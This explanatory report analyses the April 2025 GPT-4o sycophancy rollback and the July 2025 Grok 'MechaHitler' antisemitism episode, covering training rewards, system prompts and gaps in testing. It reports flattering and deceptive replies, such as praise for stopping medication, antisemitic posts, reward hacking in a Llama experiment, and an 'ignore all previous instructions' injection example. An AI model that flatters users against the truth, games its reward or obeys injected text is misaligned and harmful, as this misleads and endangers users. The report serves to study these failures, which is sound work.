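# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the July 2025 Grok antisemitism episode

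## What happened, and the layers that set a chatbot's behaviour

The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback was OpenAI's withdrawal, in late April 2025, of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their own interests. After the update reached all users on 25 April, people began posting screenshots of ChatGPT praising almost anything they typed. One Reddit user wrote that they had told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and, as Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster at the cost of several animals, and ChatGPT complimented them too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists further cases, including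 praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick and a user whom ChatGPT told, after an hour's chat, that they were a divine messenger. These are users' own accounts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. The company accepted the general complaint, however, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Within days it had restored an earlier version of the model.

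The Grok antisemitism episode took place on X on 8 July 2025. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the parent of X. People can use it privately in an app, or tag @grok in a post on X and get a public answer. In the July episode, the public account called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. It identified a woman in a screenshot as someone called Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and added "that surname? Every damn time". When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the "problem", it answered Adolf Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that what appears to be the video behind the screenshot had been online since 2021, and that the account the bot tagged appeared to have no connection with the woman. Associated Press'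 *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports that the bot also repeated the trope that Jews run Hollywood. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some users goaded the bot into worse replies, but in some cases the Nazi references came without prompting. xAI disabled the bot that day, after about 16 hours, took posts down, and apologised at the end of the week.

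### Weights, system prompt and context

ChatGPT and Grok produce answers in the same basic way. A language model reads some text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on the model and on the text, which can be divided into two parts written by different people.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. A very large number of users share one set of weights, so changing them affects every conversation. Only the developer can change the weights of a model like GPT-4o, either by training it further or by loading another version. This is slow work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year or so after its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, about one every two or three months. Undoing a change is also awkward, because the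 weights contain no written instruction to flatter the user that an engineer could delete. The quick remedy is a rollback, which returns the live product to an earlier version and took about a day in April 2025.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation to instruct the model. Users mostly do not see it. Anyone with access to the file can rewrite it in plain language, and the changes take effect without retraining. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how xAI edited Grok's published prompt in July 2025. The company deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims on 9 July, added a similar one on 12 July, and was editing the prompt again on 15 July. Earlier, in February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed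 a single employee and said the company had reverted the edit as soon as users pointed it out, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The article also quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

The effect of a given sentence in a system prompt is harder to predict. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update, but the prompt works only by shifting the model's predictions, and the model does not execute it like program code. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. The same instruction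 can therefore have different effects in models with different weights or in different conversations.

Context is everything the model reads before it answers. Strictly, that includes the system prompt, but most of it is the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and web pages or social media posts that the software has fetched. Each new message or fetched page changes it. Starting a new conversation is the usual way to clear the context, but ChatGPT can carry over a memory of the user and custom instructions, which are standing requests that the user writes once. Context can also be lost during a very long chat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, notes that the software cuts conversations that outgrow the model's capacity, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still read.

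In April, OpenAI changed the model's weights by training a new version of GPT-4o. The July change was to Grok's instructions. According to xAI, a software update reintroduced a set of old, discarded instructions, and no retraining was involved. Instructions also played some part in the April case. Georgetown Law records that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But OpenAI's own explanation is about training. It first edited the system prompt, claiming only that this reduced the harm, and then replaced the model.

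### How post-training shapes the weights

A model first learns from a huge bulk of text, simply by predicting it. The result is a base model, and a base model is not yet an assistant. It continues text. Given a question, it may well carry on with another question, as a page of exam problems would. [*From Tokens To Agents*](#) 

A 2026 researchers' guide to language models adds that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model answers people.

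The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People or existing models write good responses to a wide range of requests, and the developer trains the model to produce similar ones. This teaches the model to treat a request as something to answer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes several responses, and each response gets a rating, called the reward signal. The developer's software then adjusts the weights slightly to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the others less likely. This process repeats across many prompts. The rating often comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on thousands of ranked comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The developer also limits how far each adjustment can go, because a model trained to maximize its ratings without such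 a limit can lose the ability to write coherent text.

A large developer uses many reward signals at once. OpenAI says its signals assess, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights both affect the resulting model. Among several other changes, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

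This process can make a model warm or blunt without anyone telling it to be. The model's manner develops over many scored answers and extends to conversations unlike any that were scored. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can teach behaviour the company did not intend, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in new situations. The Model Spec in force in April 2025 already told models not to be sycophantic, but it was a target for training, and OpenAI wrote in the document that its live models did not yet fully meet it.

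### The tests before release

Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in conversation, so developers have to test it. In 2025 OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on each candidate update to GPT-4o.

An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treated the results as a stand-in for how useful the model would be. Experienced model designers on the staff also talked to each candidate, which the company informally called a "vibe check". They judged, partly by taste, whether the replies felt helpful and respectful.

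Safety evaluations had more formal power, because a bad result could block a launch. They mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (confidently making up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It also red-teamed its most advanced models and risky new products, which means that people inside and outside the company deliberately tried to make them misbehave.

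If a candidate still looked good, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

All of this is built around new weights, but editing a system prompt doesn't change the weights. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report evaluating their prompts systematically and appear to write and revise them ad hoc.

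### Which instructions outrank which

The text in front of a model often contains conflicting demands. Developers deal with this by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources in which the higher one wins. In the Model Spec of 11 April 2025 the order ran as follows:

1. Platform: OpenAI's fixed rules, and the system messages it adds to a conversation.
2. Developer: instructions from a business or programmer building on the model.
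3. User: requests from the person in the chat.
4. Guideline: defaults that give way even to a hint. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the one against swearing.
5. No authority: the model's own earlier replies, the output of tools such as a web browser, and quoted text.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a model acting as a mathematics tutor to give hints and never the full solution. A pupil then tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. It should treat material with no authority as information, and should not follow any commands in that material unless a higher instruction explicitly gives them authority.

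That is OpenAI's ranking, and xAI may not have trained Grok on the same one, though the broad order, with the system prompt above the user and the user above fetched material, is common in the field. Models learn to follow the ranking in post-training, and they can fail to do so. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a user's request and let it override the system prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) examines why fetched text causes trouble. Any message can carry both data and an instruction, and the model has to work out which is which. In the paper's example, an assistant told to keep project details inside an organisation opens an email that implies a request to share them. If the model treats the email as a command, it lets the lowest-ranking text in the conversation override the highest.

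Those failures come from lower-ranked instructions. The hierarchy offers much less protection when a top-ranked instruction is faulty, because a model that applies the ranking correctly will follow it.

### Private chat and public reply

In April 2025, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Each saw only their own private conversations, so a user who got lavish praise could not easily tell whether others were getting it too. Apart from the system prompt and whatever the software fetched, the context consisted largely of the user's messages, their custom instructions and the model's replies.

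The @grok bot replies to users in public. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) draws on a random sample of 169,137 requests to the bot, with its replies, from March to May 2025. In 79.8% of cases, the user had tagged the bot in a reply within an existing thread. More than half of the requests sought information or asked the bot to verify a claim. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, and harassment accounted for 0.4% of requests. The sample ends about six weeks before the July episode, so it shows ordinary use rather than the episode itself.

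Bobek and colleagues found that most of the bot's replies reached few people. The replies were public in the sense that anyone could come across, copy or answer them, and that strangers had written much of what the model read first. The bot gave the answer "Adolf Hitler" to a question in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, who had been admiring its earlier replies. Torba founded Gab, a social network known for extremist content.

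## How a training update made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 2 May 2025, a week after the update reached all users, OpenAI published a long explanation of what went wrong in training. It describes a chain of causes but gives no numbers. A simple calculation shows how such a chain could work, and experiments on other models give some idea of how strong each link is.

### What OpenAI changed

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI tries many small adjustments to the training process, often tests each one separately, and then combines them in a single model for pre-launch checks. The candidates for the April update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory, fresher data, and others the company did not list. Each had looked like an improvement when tested alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

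The only change OpenAI describes in any detail is the added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. But they can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, GPT-4o already had some tendency to flatter users before April, and the update strengthened that tendency while weakening the check on it.

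OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured, how much weight it carried, or how the company turned clicks into a score. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a commentary on the episode, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A standard reward model learns from answers ranked against each other, but a click rates a single answer, so a thumbs-up for a flattering reply doesn't show that the user preferred it to an honest one.

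Users also rate a response early, sometimes before they can tell whether it helped them. Someone whose bad business plan the model praised may click thumbs-up that evening and discover the problem six months later, too late to change the rating. In its first, shorter statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

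### The reward mix, with a worked example

Suppose that training combines just two signals into one reward, R:

R = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

Here w is the share of the reward that comes from the thumbs signal, between 0 and 1. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers that follow are purely illustrative. A user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The rewards are then:

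- Honest answer: R = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering answer: R = 0.6 + 0.3w

Without the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. This lead shrinks as w grows, until both answers score 0.7 at w = 1/3. Above that point, the flattering answer scores higher. The primary signal still favors the honest answer by the same margin as before, but it counts for less in the total.

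The primary signal can also lose influence without any change to w, because the tipping point depends on how far apart each signal scores the two answers. In the example, the primary gap is 0.2 and the thumbs gap is 0.4, so the tipping point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3. If the primary gap were only 0.05, the tipping point would fall to 1/9, and a very light thumbs signal would be enough. New training data could have this effect if the primary signal's scores for competing answers were closer together in the new conversations. "Fresher data" could have contributed to sycophancy in this way, though OpenAI has not said how it did.

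### How training turns a small gap into a large change

At w = 0.4 the flattering answer leads by only 0.04, which sounds too little to notice. Reinforcement learning magnifies it. In the standard textbook form, the developer looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by a measure of how different the two models' answers are. The best solution has a simple form:

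new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(R/β)

The reward appears in an exponent, so differences in reward become ratios of probability. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is how much more reward it gets than the other answer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that β is 0.05 and the starting model flatters in 20% of cases. Each 0.05 of gap then multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7.

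| Weight on thumbs (w) | Reward, honest answer | Reward, flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 8% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 86% |

Between w = 0.25 and w = 0.5, the reward for flattery rises by 0.075 and the share of flattering answers rises from 8% to 65%. The share also rises well before flattery gets a higher reward than the honest answer, from 0.5% with no thumbs signal to 8% at w = 0.25.

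The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose a model is trained at w = 0.1, and two proposed changes would each effectively add 0.15 to w. Either change alone raises flattery to 8%, which testers might miss, or accept if the model had improved in other ways. Both together raise it to 36%. At w = 0.4, loosening the penalty by cutting β from 0.05 to 0.02 raises flattery further, from 36% to 65%.

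Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. They prove that agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, agreement is positively correlated with the exponential term. With light training, this happens when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavy training, the average is a poor predictor because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so in only 0.1% of cases, the w = 0.5 row of the table would end at 0.7% instead of 65%.

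They also tested the idea on publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less so on the others. This supports the idea that optimization amplifies whichever tendency the reward already favors.

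Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates the formula and uses reward models that learn from limited data. OpenAI has not said what penalty it used in April. The researchers also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example at w = 0.5, subtracting 0.1 would return flattery to its starting 20%. They did not train a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable automatic detector of unwarranted agreement, which the model might learn to evade.

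### Whether people really prefer flattery

The worked example assumed that users reward flattery (0.9 against 0.5). Research from before the update gave this assumption some support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

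Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on different replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

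The effect on trained models was less clear. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured fell. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot have been the only source of the behavior.

More recent experiments tested directly whether people prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Another 804 people read replies to invented conflicts. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model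 more and were keener to use it again, although it had left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, who still preferred the sycophantic replies. A 9% gap is much smaller than the one in the worked example, but under the exponential formula even a small gap can shift a model towards flattery.

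Other research examines which kinds of agreement people prefer. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues distinguished justified agreement, such as agreeing with a correct statement, from unjustified agreement. They found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. The researchers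 conclude that the claim that raters generally like agreement, and so teach models to flatter, is too strong.

But the results look worse for the cases that most resemble the April complaints, in which users made unsound claims about morality or their dealings with other people. In these cases, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters are real users choosing between answers on an open platform.

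This fits the view of the researcher John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. An outside rater who doesn't share the user's mistake has less reason to reward a model for repeating it, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nearly always come from the user. This remains a conjecture because the three datasets differ in their topics and instructions as well as in who did the judging.

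It is also hard to measure how much sycophancy post-training adds. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored the publicly released stages of three models' training. At the base-model stage, only 15–48% of responses were both coherent and relevant to the user's situation. Any comparison with the model before post-training therefore relies on a small and unusual set of answers.

### What happened when other developers trained on users' reactions

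Ratings collected by researchers are only a stand-in for thumbs clicks, and several teams have trained models on feedback closer to those clicks. About six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta. In one setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, approved of replies that encouraged them, and within a few rounds the model was giving such replies. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views however extreme they were.

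When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The experiment shows that a feedback signal can look fine on average and still train harmful behaviour towards a few users. It cannot show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement, because the researchers built these simulated users to be exploitable.

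In the Meta study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people could give to answers from the company's chatbot. People used them on about 0.1% of messages. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on Love, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

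| | No Love signal | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same. Han and colleagues explain that putting more of the training effort into earning heart reactions leaves less for the other goals. OpenAI's primary signal could have lost influence similarly, even if the company never lowered its weight.

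People tended to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, which explains the "bye" figures. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations itself, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Answers also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The study did not measure sycophancy directly, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it offered little protection against flattering users with false answers.

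Thumbs-up clicks seem to have similar faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another paper on chatbots in public use, describes models that predict these clicks as unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the paper compares the effect to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to click on final answers rather than clarifying questions, which taught the reward model to favour long answers over questions. The developers kept these predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

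A training signal can favour flattery even if it doesn't use clicks from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 appealing qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because automated graders seemed likely to link them with sycophancy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness included marking down answers that challenged the user's position. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on an opposite set for comparison. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite instructions. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing when training stopped. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce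 it. But OpenAI did not list every change in the April update, and a similar signal could have been among them.

### Memory

Better use of memory was one of the candidate changes that OpenAI said went into training. The company also said it had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. According to Lambert, ChatGPT's memory covers stored facts about the user, custom instructions and probably a search through earlier conversations. This material becomes part of the model's context, so a model with the same weights could flatter one user more than another. Lambert adds that this is very hard to test in advance, because a developer would have to invent profiles that cover the whole range of normal use.

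Later studies did find a fairly general effect of conversation history on sycophancy in other models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile, but Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves.

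Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users and 14 models, including GPT-4o. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was information about the user rather than the extra text. The effect fell to about 4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question.

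These results suggest that OpenAI was cautious about memory because it had not measured its effects fully by early May 2025. They don't show that memory caused the April episode. Neither study tested the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, and a short profile placed right before the question would influence the model more than memory did for many ChatGPT users. ChatGPT also had memory before the update, so memory alone cannot explain a change that users noticed within a day or two.

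### Whether the thumbs signal was the main cause

Seven months later, The New York Times gave a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that teams examined the components of the update, known inside the company as HH, and traced the problem to training that had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

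In the weighted sum, this means that w was too high. That fits OpenAI's statement that the primary signal had lost influence, since raising one share lowers the other. But OpenAI offered the thumbs signal as one example among several changes that may have worked together, whereas the newspaper names a single cause. The newspaper's version may reflect what staff worked out after the early assessment, or it may be a simplified account of the same findings. An ablation would help settle this. OpenAI could retrain the model leaving out one change at a time, such as the thumbs signal or the memory change, and compare the results, but it has not published such a test.

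The thumbs signal may not fully explain the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the late-March version, so the model was already flattering people before HH. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have caused the flattery in March. But the signal may not have been entirely new. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while its later statement calls the April signal "additional". OpenAI has not explained what part users' clicks played in training before then.

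## Why OpenAI's pre-release checks let the update through

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers built many slightly different versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then tried those on some users, and the version known as HH stood out. Staff on the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought something was wrong with it, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The team's hands-on testing was the only check known to have given a warning and the only one that didn't produce a score.

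### What the offline and safety tests measured

OpenAI said its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good" but were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The company has not published the evaluation prompts or scores.

An experiment on a later model shows how completely a knowledge test can miss sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. System prompts told one version to put accuracy first, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree with the user even against the facts. The fourth had no special instruction. All four answered 12,032 general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, in which no user expresses an opinion. They also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. Finally,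 they responded to more than 8,000 prompts about personal situations and opinions, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply accepted the user's assumptions without question.

| Instruction to the model | Correct on MMLU-Pro | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Be supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
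| Agree, even against the facts | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

The MMLU-Pro scores are almost identical, although the last model abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. A sycophantic model can still answer correctly when there is no user to please. Naveed and Fain changed only the instructions, whereas OpenAI retrained HH, so the comparison is not exact. But OpenAI's mathematics and coding tests probably missed sycophancy for the same reason. Its personality tests should have been better at detecting it, though OpenAI has not said which traits they scored. If they rewarded warmth, HH may even have done well on them.

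The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user. When ChatGPT lavishly praises a bad business plan, the user is not malicious and the reply contains nothing forbidden. The tests of high-stakes questions about suicide and health were more relevant, and might have caught HH if they had included a user proudly announcing that they had stopped taking their medication. Such an announcement invites praise more than a question about stopping does. OpenAI has not said whether the tests included a case like this.

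HH may have had no red-teaming, because OpenAI expected it to be a "fairly subtle update". The company has since admitted that its reviews of general behaviour were less robust and formal than those of the safety risks it already tracked.

Georgetown Law links the launch to wider cuts in safety work at OpenAI. It cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025, two weeks before the rollout began, that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have made a difference, but neither OpenAI nor the employees in the New York Times article said anyone rushed the tests of HH. More time on the existing tests would not have helped much if none of them measured sycophancy.

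### The missing sycophancy test

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that tests for sycophancy were in development.

The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. It said that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a user who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". A developer can test the first requirement by asking the same question twice, adding the user's opinion the second time, and comparing the answers.

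Sharma and colleagues had published a test of this kind in 2023. In it, a model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, with and without a remark from the user, such as that they really like the work. When Naveed and Fain ran the test on GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, saying that the user really liked the work made the feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. Saying that the user really disliked it made the feedback more positive in only 2.2%.

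Anthropic had developed an even earlier test in 2022 and made it public. In each item, the user states a view on philosophy, politics or research into language technology, and the model chooses between two answers. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions matched it 72–80% of the time, depending on the subject. Some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were astounded OpenAI had no such test of its own by 2025.

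It's less certain that Anthropic's test would have stopped HH. The April complaints were mostly about praise for users and their plans, which the test does not measure. A model can also be sycophantic in one way and less so in another, so it could pass one test and fail a different one. In Naveed and Fain's feedback test, for example, the model with no special instruction was slightly more responsive to "I really like" than the one told to agree with everything (94.7% against 90.4%).

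OpenAI would also have needed to decide what score was too high, since GPT-4o already flattered people before HH. The obvious comparison was GG, the late-March version. Running both versions through the published tests could have given staff a measurement where they had only vague unease, though not necessarily a decisive one.

### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the training because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward signal. A good check would have measured something that training did not directly reward.

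It also used side-by-side preferences, which may have overlapped with training too. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. The article does not say whether HH was one of those updates.

The earlier example of the weak business plan shows the effect of this overlap. With half the reward coming from the thumbs signal, training raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to 65%. This would raise the average thumbs score from 0.58 to 0.76 and lower the average score on the primary signal from 0.76 to 0.67. An A/B test that counted only thumbs would show a clear improvement, and a bigger one if the model became even more flattering.

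The test also measured how often people came back. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had been tracking such figures closely since early 2023, when Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, and his colleagues hired an audience measurement company. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return for flattery, and a return rate does not distinguish between the two.

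OpenAI used the A/B test both to check several candidate models and to choose among them. If users liked flattery and some candidates flattered more than others, choosing the most popular one would tend to select a more flattering model. Shapira and colleagues saw the same effect when they picked the best of many individual answers. In April, this selection came on top of training that already rewarded users' approval.

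The figures were also averages over a limited period, so they could hide serious harm to a few users or harm that took weeks to appear. OpenAI has not said how long the test lasted or how many people took part.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

All this depends on how much people like sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues found that the people they tested preferred them, but the alternative was a disapproving answer. For the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to do the opposite.

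Participants not only rated the sycophantic version's answers higher but also trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants said this of the disapproving version. This is a problem for any test based on ratings, because users will not mark a chatbot down for flattery they don't notice.

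In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues told 801 people that either a person or an AI had written the replies they read. People rated the replies labeled as human higher, but sycophancy increased trust and willingness to return under either label. Across the three experiments, sycophantic replies scored 9–15% higher in quality.

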